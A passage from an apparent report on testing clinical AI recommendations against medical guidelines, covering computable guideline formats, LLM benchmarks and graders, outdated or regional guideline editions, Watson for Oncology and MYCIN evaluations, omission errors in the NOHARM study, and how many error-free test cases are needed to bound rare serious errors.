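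The reviewer therefore can't judge whether "Start an ACE inhibitor" is right without knowing these facts. A decision tree is a natural way to write them down, with a question at each fork and a treatment at the end of each path. The reviewer has to confirm that the AI took the right path for the patient before judging the treatment. If the AI missed the pregnancy, all its later recommendations may match the guideline for a patient who isn't pregnant.

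### From prose to something a computer can run

*Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* distinguishes four levels of guideline knowledge: the published text; a semi-structured version, such as a decision tree; a structured specification with standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests; and software running inside a hospital's record system. A physician can check a prescription against any of them, but a conventional program needs the last two.

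Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a standard language for writing the logic at those levels. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) gives examples of what CQL can check, such as whether a patient has a diagnosis code for diabetes or a medication list that includes insulin. For the blood-pressure recommendation, a query could retrieve the diagnosis, the latest readings and the estimated risk, then check the prescriptions for a suitable drug.

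A CQL query reads only coded data. If a physician wrote in the notes that the patient had fainted on the drug or did not want it, the query would not find this and would report a missed treatment. This is a serious gap because physicians often use free text to explain why they departed from a guideline.

Eapen and colleagues tried to fill it by having an LLM answer yes-or-no questions about the notes whenever a CQL rule referred to them. On 100 test statements, half of them true, the smaller model was right 72% of the time and the larger one 93%. The smaller model wrongly found the condition in 17 of the 50 cases where it was absent. Both models were small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so 93% is probably a low estimate of what is possible now.

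Translating the guideline can also change its meaning. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to convert cancer guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which covers England and Wales. The LLM listed the medical terms in the text and the relations between them, then wrote rules. One rule, in plain words, is "offer a pancreatic CT scan if the patient has obstructive jaundice". Three clinicians compared each rule with the original and judged most correct.

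The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent" in some rules. One recommendation was to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, but the LLM did not encode this order because it did not represent the drainage as a separate action. A few passages produced no rule. One of these required every cancer alliance to have rapid access to a type of scan, which cannot be checked against one patient because it concerns how a region organises care.

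When Gupta and colleagues ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 invented patients, about 89% of the recommendations the rules produced were correct, but they produced only about 77% of the recommendations they should have. Some errors came from extracting the patients' details, not from the rules. If a hospital checked an AI's recommendations against such a system, a recommendation missing from the system would let the AI's omission pass, and a wrong one would mark sound advice as an error. Gupta and colleagues conclude that experts still need to review the rules.

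One way to do that review is to translate the code back into readable statements. In *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine*, a data specialist who had not seen the original definitions did this, and nine clinicians from six hospitals checked whether the meaning had been preserved. *Development of computable guidelines* recommends starting earlier, with specialists drafting the code while the panel drafts the text. Two physicians would probably also disagree about the meaning of a phrase that nobody can code, such as "if symptoms are significant".

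These formats are still more common in research than in clinics. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language*, published in October 2026, reports that evidence of validated use in working systems is limited.

### Building test cases from 436 monographs

LLMs make it possible to check a treatment plan without turning the whole guideline into code. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues), published by a team at Google Research in November 2026, is the most detailed example so far. The paper draws on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that summarises guidelines and evidence for clinicians and adds expert opinion where the evidence is limited. It uses 436 of the work's monographs, each on one topic, with 354 in US editions and 82 in paired international editions.

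An LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, first extracted four things from each monograph: a treatment decision tree, the diagnoses a physician might confuse with the condition, the tests to order, and possible complications. In the treatment tree it had to keep three relations apart:

- If the monograph offers drug A *or* drug B, either one is correct.
- If it calls for A *and* B, a plan with only one of them is incomplete.
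- If it says A, *then* B should A fail, a plan that starts with B is out of order.

A program then checked the structure of each tree, for instance that every path ended in a treatment. The LLM compared each tree with its source monograph and flagged any drug, dose or test that the monograph did not mention, even if it was medically correct. This keeps the standard tied to a text that people can consult.

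Next the LLM wrote two to four patient cases for each path or extracted item, including typical, unusual and borderline ones. In the tree for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the rhythm, while a stable outpatient needs drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. Automated checks rejected any case whose details could fit another branch or gave away the answer, and the LLM tried again up to five times. This produced 32,621 verified cases from the US editions. The main benchmark is a sample of 3,200, divided equally among diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set, with 42,353 cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines.

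Specialists did not check each case, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found occasional ambiguities about the care setting and a few errors in the trees. Outsiders cannot look for more, because the licence for the monographs prevents the team from releasing the cases.

### Scoring a plan

The team scored each plan on a four-point scale.

| Score | Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent | Matches the recommendation or is a clinically appropriate alternative | An equivalent drug from the same class |
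| 3 | Minor deviation | Suboptimal but safe | Leaves out routine monitoring |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | A clinically significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | Leaves out the first-line drug |
| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign | Treats an emergency as a routine clinic visit |

Guideline adherence is the share of plans that score 4, including those that choose an equivalent drug.

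The adherence figure depends heavily on what the grader ignores. The grader was itself an LLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with several pages of instructions. A plan that gives sound initial care and promptly sends the patient to hospital or a specialist, for example, loses no marks for omitting what the hospital would do next, but it does lose marks for failing to order oxygen when the patient's oxygen level is low. These are reasonable clinical judgements, but another group of physicians might judge differently, which would change the figure.

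The scoring also favours long plans. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises omissions more than extra tests or referrals, so a model can score higher by listing every textbook option. In practice, a patient would have to undergo the extra tests and someone would have to pay for them.

To see whether the grader agreed with people, the team had nine primary care physicians rate 200 AI-written plans. The grader gave exactly the same score in 178 cases, or 89%. That sounds better than it is, because the physicians considered 158 of the plans adherent, and a grader that awarded every plan a 4 would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Merging the three kinds of deviation shows where the grader went wrong:

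| | Physician: adherent | Physician: deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: adherent** | 150 | 13 |
| **Grader: deviation** | 8 | 29 |

The grader passed 13 (31%) of the 42 plans in which a physician found a deviation. It also marked down 8 plans that the physicians accepted. These errors partly cancel in the average, so the grader's adherence rate of 81.5% is close to the physicians' 79%. The grader is therefore more useful for comparing models than for approving one patient's prescription.

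Even these figures probably make the grader look better than it is. The team tuned its instructions on the same 200 plans, and the physicians saw an earlier version's rating before giving their own, which may have biased their ratings towards it. Only one plan was a major deviation, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether the grader recognises dangerous advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for an independent, blinded test with more severe errors. The grader was consistent, however, giving the same score 98.5% of the time when run again and 96% of the time when the team padded the plans to more than twice their length without changing the clinical actions.

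### How well the models did

The team tested seven Gemini models. Without help, adherence ranged from 71.6% for the weakest to 83.1% for the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows how the best model's scores changed with the information it received.

| What the model had besides the case | Adherent | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.1% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Web search, with four drafts merged into one | 84.6% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 0.4% |
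| Up to five full monographs it chose itself | 88.9% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Excerpts it chose itself | 91.3% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| The right monograph in full | 92.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| The right excerpt | 96.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Major deviations stayed below 1% for every model in every set-up, but nearly one in ten of the best model's unaided plans had a moderate deviation, which is by definition clinically significant. A reviewer who checked only for dangerous prescriptions would miss most of the errors.

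The 96.2% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the model was given the "right excerpt", the section from which the team had built the case and its answer. An AI in a clinic won't be given that section. When the model had to pick monographs by title, it found the right one for 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of diagnosis cases, where the symptoms could point to many conditions. It reached 91.3% when it chose its own excerpts.

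Giving the model more text did not always help. One patient had back pain with weakness in the foot, a sign of nerve damage that calls for an immediate MRI scan. The model usually recommended the scan when given the relevant excerpt, but with the whole monograph it usually recommended waiting, because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain in the first six weeks. Excerpts, however, can omit needed information. In a case of Crohn's disease with an infected passage near the anus, the model received only the section on tests and left out the antibiotics, which were in the section on treatment.

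So a model can be given the correct passage and still follow the wrong branch of the guideline. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) likewise found that models identified guideline content more often than they applied it in conversation.

Gemini models extracted the trees, wrote the cases, produced the answers and graded them, which could favour plans written in Gemini's style. The team did not test other companies' models or Google's larger ones. The ranking of the set-ups is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

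### The right edition for the right country

The blood-pressure recommendation at the start of this section is from the 2025 US guideline, which lowered the risk threshold for starting a drug from 10% to 7.5%. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk. He should now start a drug, whereas the old guideline would have had him only change his habits. If an AI recommends no drug for him, a reviewer who learned the old guideline may not notice the error.

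Such changes are frequent. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the publisher revised 283 of the US monographs, 140 of them in ways that would alter care. The team wrote 630 cases that depended on these changes. Without web search or the updated monograph, the seven models followed the new recommendation 70.9% of the time on average, and often gave the old one instead. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and providing the updated monograph raised it by 15.

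The team also gave the models the outdated monograph. Adherence fell well below the unaided level for all seven, even though some would have given the newer recommendation without it. Connecting an AI to a hospital's guideline library can therefore make its advice worse if nobody removes old editions. The AI may quote the superseded passage accurately, so a reviewer who checks only the quotation will miss the error.

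A guideline's country matters as much as its date. US guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated cardiovascular risk. NICE advises calculating the risk first and routinely offering the drug if it is 10% or more. A 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a risk of 4.5% should start a statin in Chicago but would not routinely be offered one in Manchester.

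In 731 pairs of cases like this, the models had information about which country the patient was in, yet they scored 11.1 points lower on average on the international version than on the US one. Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points and slightly lowered the US score. Giving the models the correct regional monograph raised the international score by 18.9 points and narrowed the gap to 5.4 points. Some plans used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. These plans could easily mislead a British reviewer because they would look local.

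Countries can read the evidence correctly and still recommend different treatments. *grade guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation* quotes the advice to "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions". Two panels can agree on how many heart attacks a statin prevents but disagree on whether the benefit to low-risk patients justifies the cost and taking a pill every day. A standard for checking therefore has to name the guideline, its edition and the country. Otherwise, two reviewers may correctly mark the same prescription differently because they are using different guidelines.

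### When departing from the guideline is right

Guidelines themselves support Parsons and Rodman's view that departing from a guideline can be good medicine. *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines*, for example, describes its recommendations as guidance for typical patients. There are at least five common reasons to depart from a guideline.

Most guidelines cover one disease. A patient with heart failure, diabetes and arthritis may qualify for a dozen drugs under three guidelines, none of which covers the combination. The physician needs to depart from a guideline only when it has no branch for the patient's combination of illnesses. One of the Google team's cases, a 68-year-old man with knee arthritis and high blood pressure, needs no departure. The monograph already recommends an anti-inflammatory gel over tablets for him because tablets could raise his blood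 pressure and harm his kidneys.

When a guideline panel makes a recommendation conditional, it expects that a substantial number of informed patients would decline the treatment. If 30% would, a clinic that gives the treatment to everyone is probably ignoring some patients' wishes, even though its adherence score would be 100%. Patients can also refuse strongly recommended treatments, but a high refusal rate would suggest that someone is explaining those treatments badly.

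**Local supply.** The recommended drug may be out of stock, or the test that shows who needs it may be unavailable. *Evidence-Based Consensus on the Diagnosis and Treatment of Advanced HER2-Positive and HER2-Low*, which covers breast cancer treatment in Colombia, made 17 of its 22 recommendations conditional because of limited evidence or local feasibility. It explicitly allows them to be adapted to available resources.

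Guidelines from respected medical bodies can conflict, as they do over statins. A hospital can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which guideline to use, but a physician may still have a good reason to follow a different one. For example, a specialist guideline may cover the patient's rare condition in more detail.

A recommendation with low certainty may be overturned by the next good trial, and guidelines take time to catch up. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical update cycle at more than two years. In its test, a ten-year-old recommendation on choosing lenses for cataract surgery received a mean score of 1.53 for clinical acceptability, compared with 3.73 for an update that experts had prepared with AI. A physician who departed from the old recommendation shortly before the update might have given better care than one who followed it.

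### Recording a departure without excusing every departure

The Google team's scale does not account for most of these reasons, because it compares a plan with the monograph, and the written cases include little about patients' wishes or whether a drug is in stock. A hospital could add a category for justified departures, but if "clinical judgement" were enough to qualify, reviewers could put any error in it.

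A safer method is to make two separate judgements. The reviewer first scores the recommendation against the guideline, ignoring any reason given for departing from it, and then decides whether that reason holds. The reason should refer to a fact that someone else could check, as in these examples.

| Reason | What the record should contain | Too vague to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Several illnesses | The other illness or drug, and the harm the physician expects from the combination | "Complex patient" |
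| Patient preference | The options the physician explained and the patient's choice | "Patient declined" |
| Local supply | What was unavailable on that date, and why the substitute was the next best | "Not available" |
| Conflicting guidelines | Both passages, with editions, and why the second fits this patient better | "Guidelines differ" |
| Thin or old evidence | The certainty rating, and any newer study | "Evidence is weak" |

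The same criterion applies when an LLM gives the reason. A reference to last Tuesday's kidney test is useful because the reviewer can check it in the record.

The amount of explanation required can depend on the strength of the recommendation. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* states that clinicians should document a rationale when they depart from a strong recommendation. For a conditional recommendation, a short note of the patient's choice may be enough. The severity of the deviation should also matter. For a major deviation, a hospital could require a second clinician to accept the reason before the order goes out, since a mistake could kill the patient.

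The hospital should also report the two judgements separately. Suppose 830 of 1,000 recommendations follow the guideline, 60 depart from it for reasons that reviewers accept, and 110 depart without a good reason. Adherence is 83%, and another 6% are justified departures. If the hospital published only the combined 89%, it could improve the figure by accepting weaker reasons for departing from the guideline. If it published both figures, a sudden rise in justified departures would prompt someone, preferably a clinician who had not approved them, to read a sample.

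Some reasons for departing from the guideline will recur. If physicians keep avoiding a recommended drug in frail patients who fall, and their reason is sound each time, the hospital can add a branch for those patients to its own version of the standard. Physicians then no longer have to justify that choice each time, and the hospital can test whether the AI makes the same choice.

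## Testing the AI's recommendations before they reach patients

After choosing a guideline and a way to score departures from it, a hospital can test an AI before any patient's care depends on its advice. The natural order is to run the AI on past cases, have experts rate its advice without knowing who wrote it, and then run it alongside real care without showing clinicians its advice. The last step is to let a few clinicians use it under close supervision, which is the only stage that can expose a patient to a wrong recommendation.

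| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | How often the AI matches the guideline or the treatment patients received, over many cases at low cost | Whether the treatment they received was right |
| Blinded expert rating | Whether specialists accept the advice when they don't know a computer wrote it | Errors that the specialists share |
| Silent testing | How the AI performs on the hospital's current patients, with the data available at the time | What clinicians would do with the advice |
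| Limited use | Whether clinicians follow the advice, and how long checking takes | Rare errors, because few patients take part |

### From old records to real patients

Past cases are easy to use because the records already exist, but the records rarely contain everything the doctors knew. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma* tested three LLMs on a national liver cancer registry, using the guidelines in force when each patient was diagnosed. The registry did not record where in the liver a tumour lay or how close it was to blood vessels, which can determine whether a surgeon can remove it. When an LLM disagreed with the treatment a patient received, it may have lacked information the doctors had.

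Silent testing means running the AI on real cases while hiding its output from the people giving care. Physicians treat their patients as usual, so a specialist can judge both the AI's recommendation and the physician's independent decision for each patient. The AI has to work from the record as it stands at the time, even if the medication list is out of date or a blood test hasn't come back. Because patients receive the physician's treatment, the hospital can't learn how they would have fared on the AI's.

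The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output reveals a physician's mistake. Someone outside the care team could watch for urgent disagreements and warn the physician. This protects the patient, but the physician's answer in that case is no longer independent.

Comparing an AI's recommendations with physicians' decisions is much less informative if the physicians can see the AI's output. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) covered a virtual urgent-care clinic where physicians could open the AI's suggestions before deciding. Across 461 visits, raters judged 77% of the AI's recommendations optimal, against 67% of the physicians' decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post. Physicians may have followed the AI's suggestions in some cases, so the 67% doesn't show how they would have done alone. The AI gave advice only when its confidence was high,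 according to Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?*, so the 77% excludes the cases it declined. The company K Health funded the work.

The last stage of testing is limited use with patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic described their symptoms to an AI called AMIE before seeing a physician. No conversation had to be stopped for safety reasons, which is reassuring about common dangers but provides little evidence about rare ones.

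### MYCIN's blinded test

A blinded test of the rule-based program MYCIN in the 1970s is still a good model. An earlier test of its advice on blood infections had been hard to interpret, partly because the specialists knew which answers came from the computer and partly because they disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues removed the first problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). They took ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain, and collected ten prescriptions for each. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that any came from a computer.

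| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most specialists accepted the prescription | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with only 65%, which shows how much the specialists disagreed. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, which would have covered the infection each time, but many specialists wanted a different or broader combination. Their caution was reasonable because they were judging what a careful doctor should do before the laboratory identifies the organism, but an "unacceptable" rating did not mean the treatment would have failed.

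The treating physicians also covered every infection, but by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A test that counted only missed infections would have given the physicians the same score as MYCIN.

Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. They had picked varied and difficult cases because ten consecutive patients might have been too alike to test the program fully. The 65% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary patients.

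### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Most published studies compared its recommendations with those of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), reported 93% agreement on 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, India.

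The result depended on how agreement was defined. The AI and the board were counted as agreeing if the board's treatment appeared under either "recommended" or "for consideration". Using this definition, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled studies of several cancers and found 81.5% agreement. Agreement fell to 52.7% when they counted only "recommended" treatments, though this figure came from a somewhat larger group of patients.

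The Bengaluru board also did a second, blinded review of the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, to account for treatments that had become available since the original decision. This was a fair reason, but reviewing only the disagreements can't lower the agreement rate, only raise it. An earlier Healthcare IT News article on the 638 cases, *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds*, reported 90% agreement, and 73% in a separate retrospective analysis.

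The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reports that agreement with Watson ranged from 23.2% to 95.8% across 26 studies in five countries. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese study in which the main reason for disagreement was cost, which has little to do with whether Watson was right. It also describes a Thai study in which overall agreement was almost the same on past cases (81%) and new ones (80%), but agreement on rectal cancer fell from 94% to 76% and agreement on cervical cancer rose from 56% to 78%.

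In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported that two internal IBM presentations from 2017 described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*, 2018). In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer centre that trained Watson, said it believed this was a system test and not advice about a real patient. The documents did not mention any harm to patients.

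They blamed Watson's training, in which one or two doctors per cancer type had used invented cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Watson therefore learned those doctors' preferences, which sometimes departed from national guidelines. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that training Watson on old patient records would have taught it outdated treatments.

Andrew Norden, who was IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer and a co-author of the Bengaluru study, said in a presentation that the agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

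Watson could agree with a board often and still give dangerous advice, because the studies checked whether the board's choice was among the options Watson listed as acceptable, not whether every option was safe. If a board chose chemotherapy alone for a bleeding patient, and Watson listed both that and chemotherapy plus bevacizumab, the case would count as agreement. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) advised hospitals to ask whether a vendor could show that its system worked on their own data, under realistic conditions, before committing to it. Silent testing is one way to show this.

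### Chatbots against cancer guidelines

The same problem appeared in the first prominent test of ChatGPT on cancer treatment. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (*JAMA Oncology*, 2023), Chen, Kann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about 26 diagnoses, phrasing the question four ways for each. Oncologists compared the 104 answers with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a widely used US standard.

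Of the 104 answers, 102 recommended a treatment, and all of those included at least one treatment that the guidelines supported. But 35 of the 102 (34.3%) also included one that the guidelines did not support. In 13 of the 104 answers (12.5%), the chatbot recommended something that was not part of any recommended treatment. A test that required only one correct option would have passed all 102 answers that recommended a treatment. Chen and colleagues noted that even experts find it hard to spot a wrong treatment among right ones.

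The wording of the question also affected how often answers contained invented treatments. When the question mentioned the NCCN, 1 of 26 answers contained one, compared with 6 of 26 when it asked "What is the treatment for" the disease. The three oncologists who scored each answer all agreed on only 62% of the scores, and they often disagreed because the answer was unclear.

Later studies have tested recommendations for individual patients rather than for diagnoses alone. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reports ChatGPT's recommendations for treating 30 German patients after surgery. ChatGPT fully matched the national guidelines in 21 cases (70%), with minor deviations in four and major ones in five. It fully matched them for all ten patients with stage I disease but only 11 of the 20 with more advanced disease, where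 there is more to decide. With so few patients, the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 85%.

Results also depend on the model and the information it can access. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one LLM agreed substantially with the board, while a second was more cautious and agreed less. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model with access to guidelines, agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model without that access. The models differed in both training and access to guidelines, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

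Where specialists disagree, testing an AI against a single right answer makes little sense. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* instead compared four LLMs' answers with the votes of 61 to 69 breast cancer experts on each of 81 questions. A hospital could use such votes to distinguish an AI whose answer matches that of a large minority of experts from one whose answer almost no expert would give.

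Most of these studies used models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The best model in the BMJ Best Practice benchmark followed the guidance in 83% of cases unaided.

### NOHARM and the errors of omission

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm directly. They used real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering details to protect the patients. The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice.

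Each case had a list of actions a doctor might plausibly take, from ordering a blood count to sending the patient to an emergency department, with 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9 on how far its benefits outweighed its harms. An AI could therefore err by recommending a harmful action (commission) or by leaving out a needed one (omission). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

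Wu and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every system also did worse on variants of the cases, although the right advice had not changed.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, protective drugs and close monitoring. Guidance calls for stopping nivolumab after such a reaction, but a reviewer who did not know this could mistake Gemini's plan for a careful one because of its precautions.

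Omissions are harder to notice, because a reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the screen. Wu and colleagues write that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

The percentages measure the potential for severe harm, not actual injuries. An LLM graded the plans. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. The cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to seek help. Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of them, a higher share than for any of the LLMs, so an AI with a worrying error rate could still help a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

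The same paper reports a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for these cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those with conventional resources, but lower than many AI systems working alone. These physicians often left out appropriate suggestions from the AI. A hospital therefore can't predict the quality of physician-reviewed care by testing the AI alone.

### Why adherence is not benefit

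All these tests compare the AI with experts or with what experts wrote, so none can detect an error that the AI and the experts share. If a standard drug does not work, an AI that recommends it will still score well until a trial changes the guideline. A guideline may also be unsuitable for a patient who has several illnesses or would refuse the treatment. Better treatment plans may not improve patients' health either. In a large Kenyan trial, AI support improved treatment plans, but there was no statistically significant fall in treatment failures.

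An independent check needs evidence that comes from neither the AI nor the reviewer. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study that collected such evidence at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers could revise their plans after LLM feedback. Physicians examined the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which were assisted, and laboratory tests showed whether patients had certain common conditions. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients, but that doesn't show the new prescriptions were better.

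A plan can also follow the guideline but order too much. In a study in *NEJM AI*, LLMs were given the records of 200 patient visits. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the tests and referrals they recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the treating physicians'. The Russian news report *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* (Hi-News.ru, 2026) puts the figures at $314 for the LLMs and $97 for the physicians, and adds that the LLMs suggested tests even when the physician saw no reason for any.

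Other comparisons had similar results. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most LLMs unnecessarily escalated care more often than physicians did. Raters in the AMIE study, who did not know who wrote each plan, found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

Extra tests can harm patients as well as cost money. Suppose an AI orders a test for 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the disease. If the test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, it would find nine people with the disease and raise about 50 false alarms, each of which may lead to a scan, a biopsy or weeks of worry. NOHARM would penalise this only lightly, because its physicians rated medical harm, not cost, and many wasteful actions fell into its "uncertain" category.

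However, a higher bill does not prove that the extra tests were unnecessary. Physicians also leave out tests that patients need, and the cost comparison does not distinguish those from needless tests. A hospital should therefore score omissions and excesses separately. LLMs may also be better at recognising waste than their plans suggest. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots could identify needless tests but had difficulty where medical experts disagreed.

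### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an AI makes no serious error in 300 test cases. If its true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the hospital can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Lijo's figure of 352 clean drafts to rule out a 0.85% defect rate is an example of this rule.

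| Cases without a serious error | Highest true rate still plausible | Serious errors this would allow in 100,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The top row applies to MYCIN, which missed no treatable infection in ten cases. It uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for very small samples. Even if physicians found no serious error in the AI's original prescriptions, the 100-patient first stage of Nolla's acne pilot in Utah could rule out only serious-error rates above about 3%. With a single error, ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

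The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of the patients the AI will treat, and that each adds new information. Versions of the same case add much less. In NOHARM, results on versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The standard formula for the effective number of cases is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the number of versions of each case and *r* is the correlation. For 1,100 tasks with 11 versions of each case, this gives about 116 to 183 independent cases.

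It also assumes that the grader recognises every serious error. The Google team's automated grader passed 31% of the plans in which physicians found a deviation. If a grader missed serious errors at that rate, the hospital would need about 4,300 cases with no serious error detected to rule out a serious error rate of 0.1%. If the developer replaces the model partway through testing, the hospital can't simply add the old cases to the new ones.

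### Rare errors and the reviewer

Few hospitals will have specialists grade 3,000 cases for every new version of the AI, so they may rely on the reviewer to catch errors that smaller tests miss. Suppose a physician approves 50 recommendations a day, or about 11,500 a year, from an AI that made no serious errors in 300 test cases. That result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 115 serious errors a year. If the true rate is 0.1%, the physician will see about one serious error a month among nearly a thousand recommendations.

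People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, so the catch rate for these errors is probably lower than for common ones. The hospital would also struggle to measure it. If later investigation showed that the physician had caught 6 of the year's 12 serious errors, the true catch rate could still be from about 21% to 79%.

False overrides make matters worse. The reviewer in the earlier break-even example caught 60% of errors and spoiled 4% of correct recommendations. At a serious error rate of 0.1%, that reviewer would remove 0.6 serious errors per 1,000 recommendations and add about 40 errors. Leaving aside the lesser errors that the reviewer also catches, review would be worthwhile only if a serious error did at least 67 times as much harm as an average false override. That is plausible if a serious error causes a fatal haemorrhage and a false override leads to a second-best blood-pressure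 drug, but not if many of the overrides are themselves dangerous.

Testers can find some rare errors faster by writing cases to expose them than by checking a random sample. In these cases, the usual treatment would be dangerous because the patient is pregnant, has failing kidneys or is bleeding. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a test of this general kind exposed Watson's bevacizumab error. The hospital can't tell from such cases how often an error occurs, but it can block the errors they reveal. For example, ordinary rule-based software can stop every bevacizumab order for a patient with severe bleeding, if someone has recorded the bleeding in a form the software can read.

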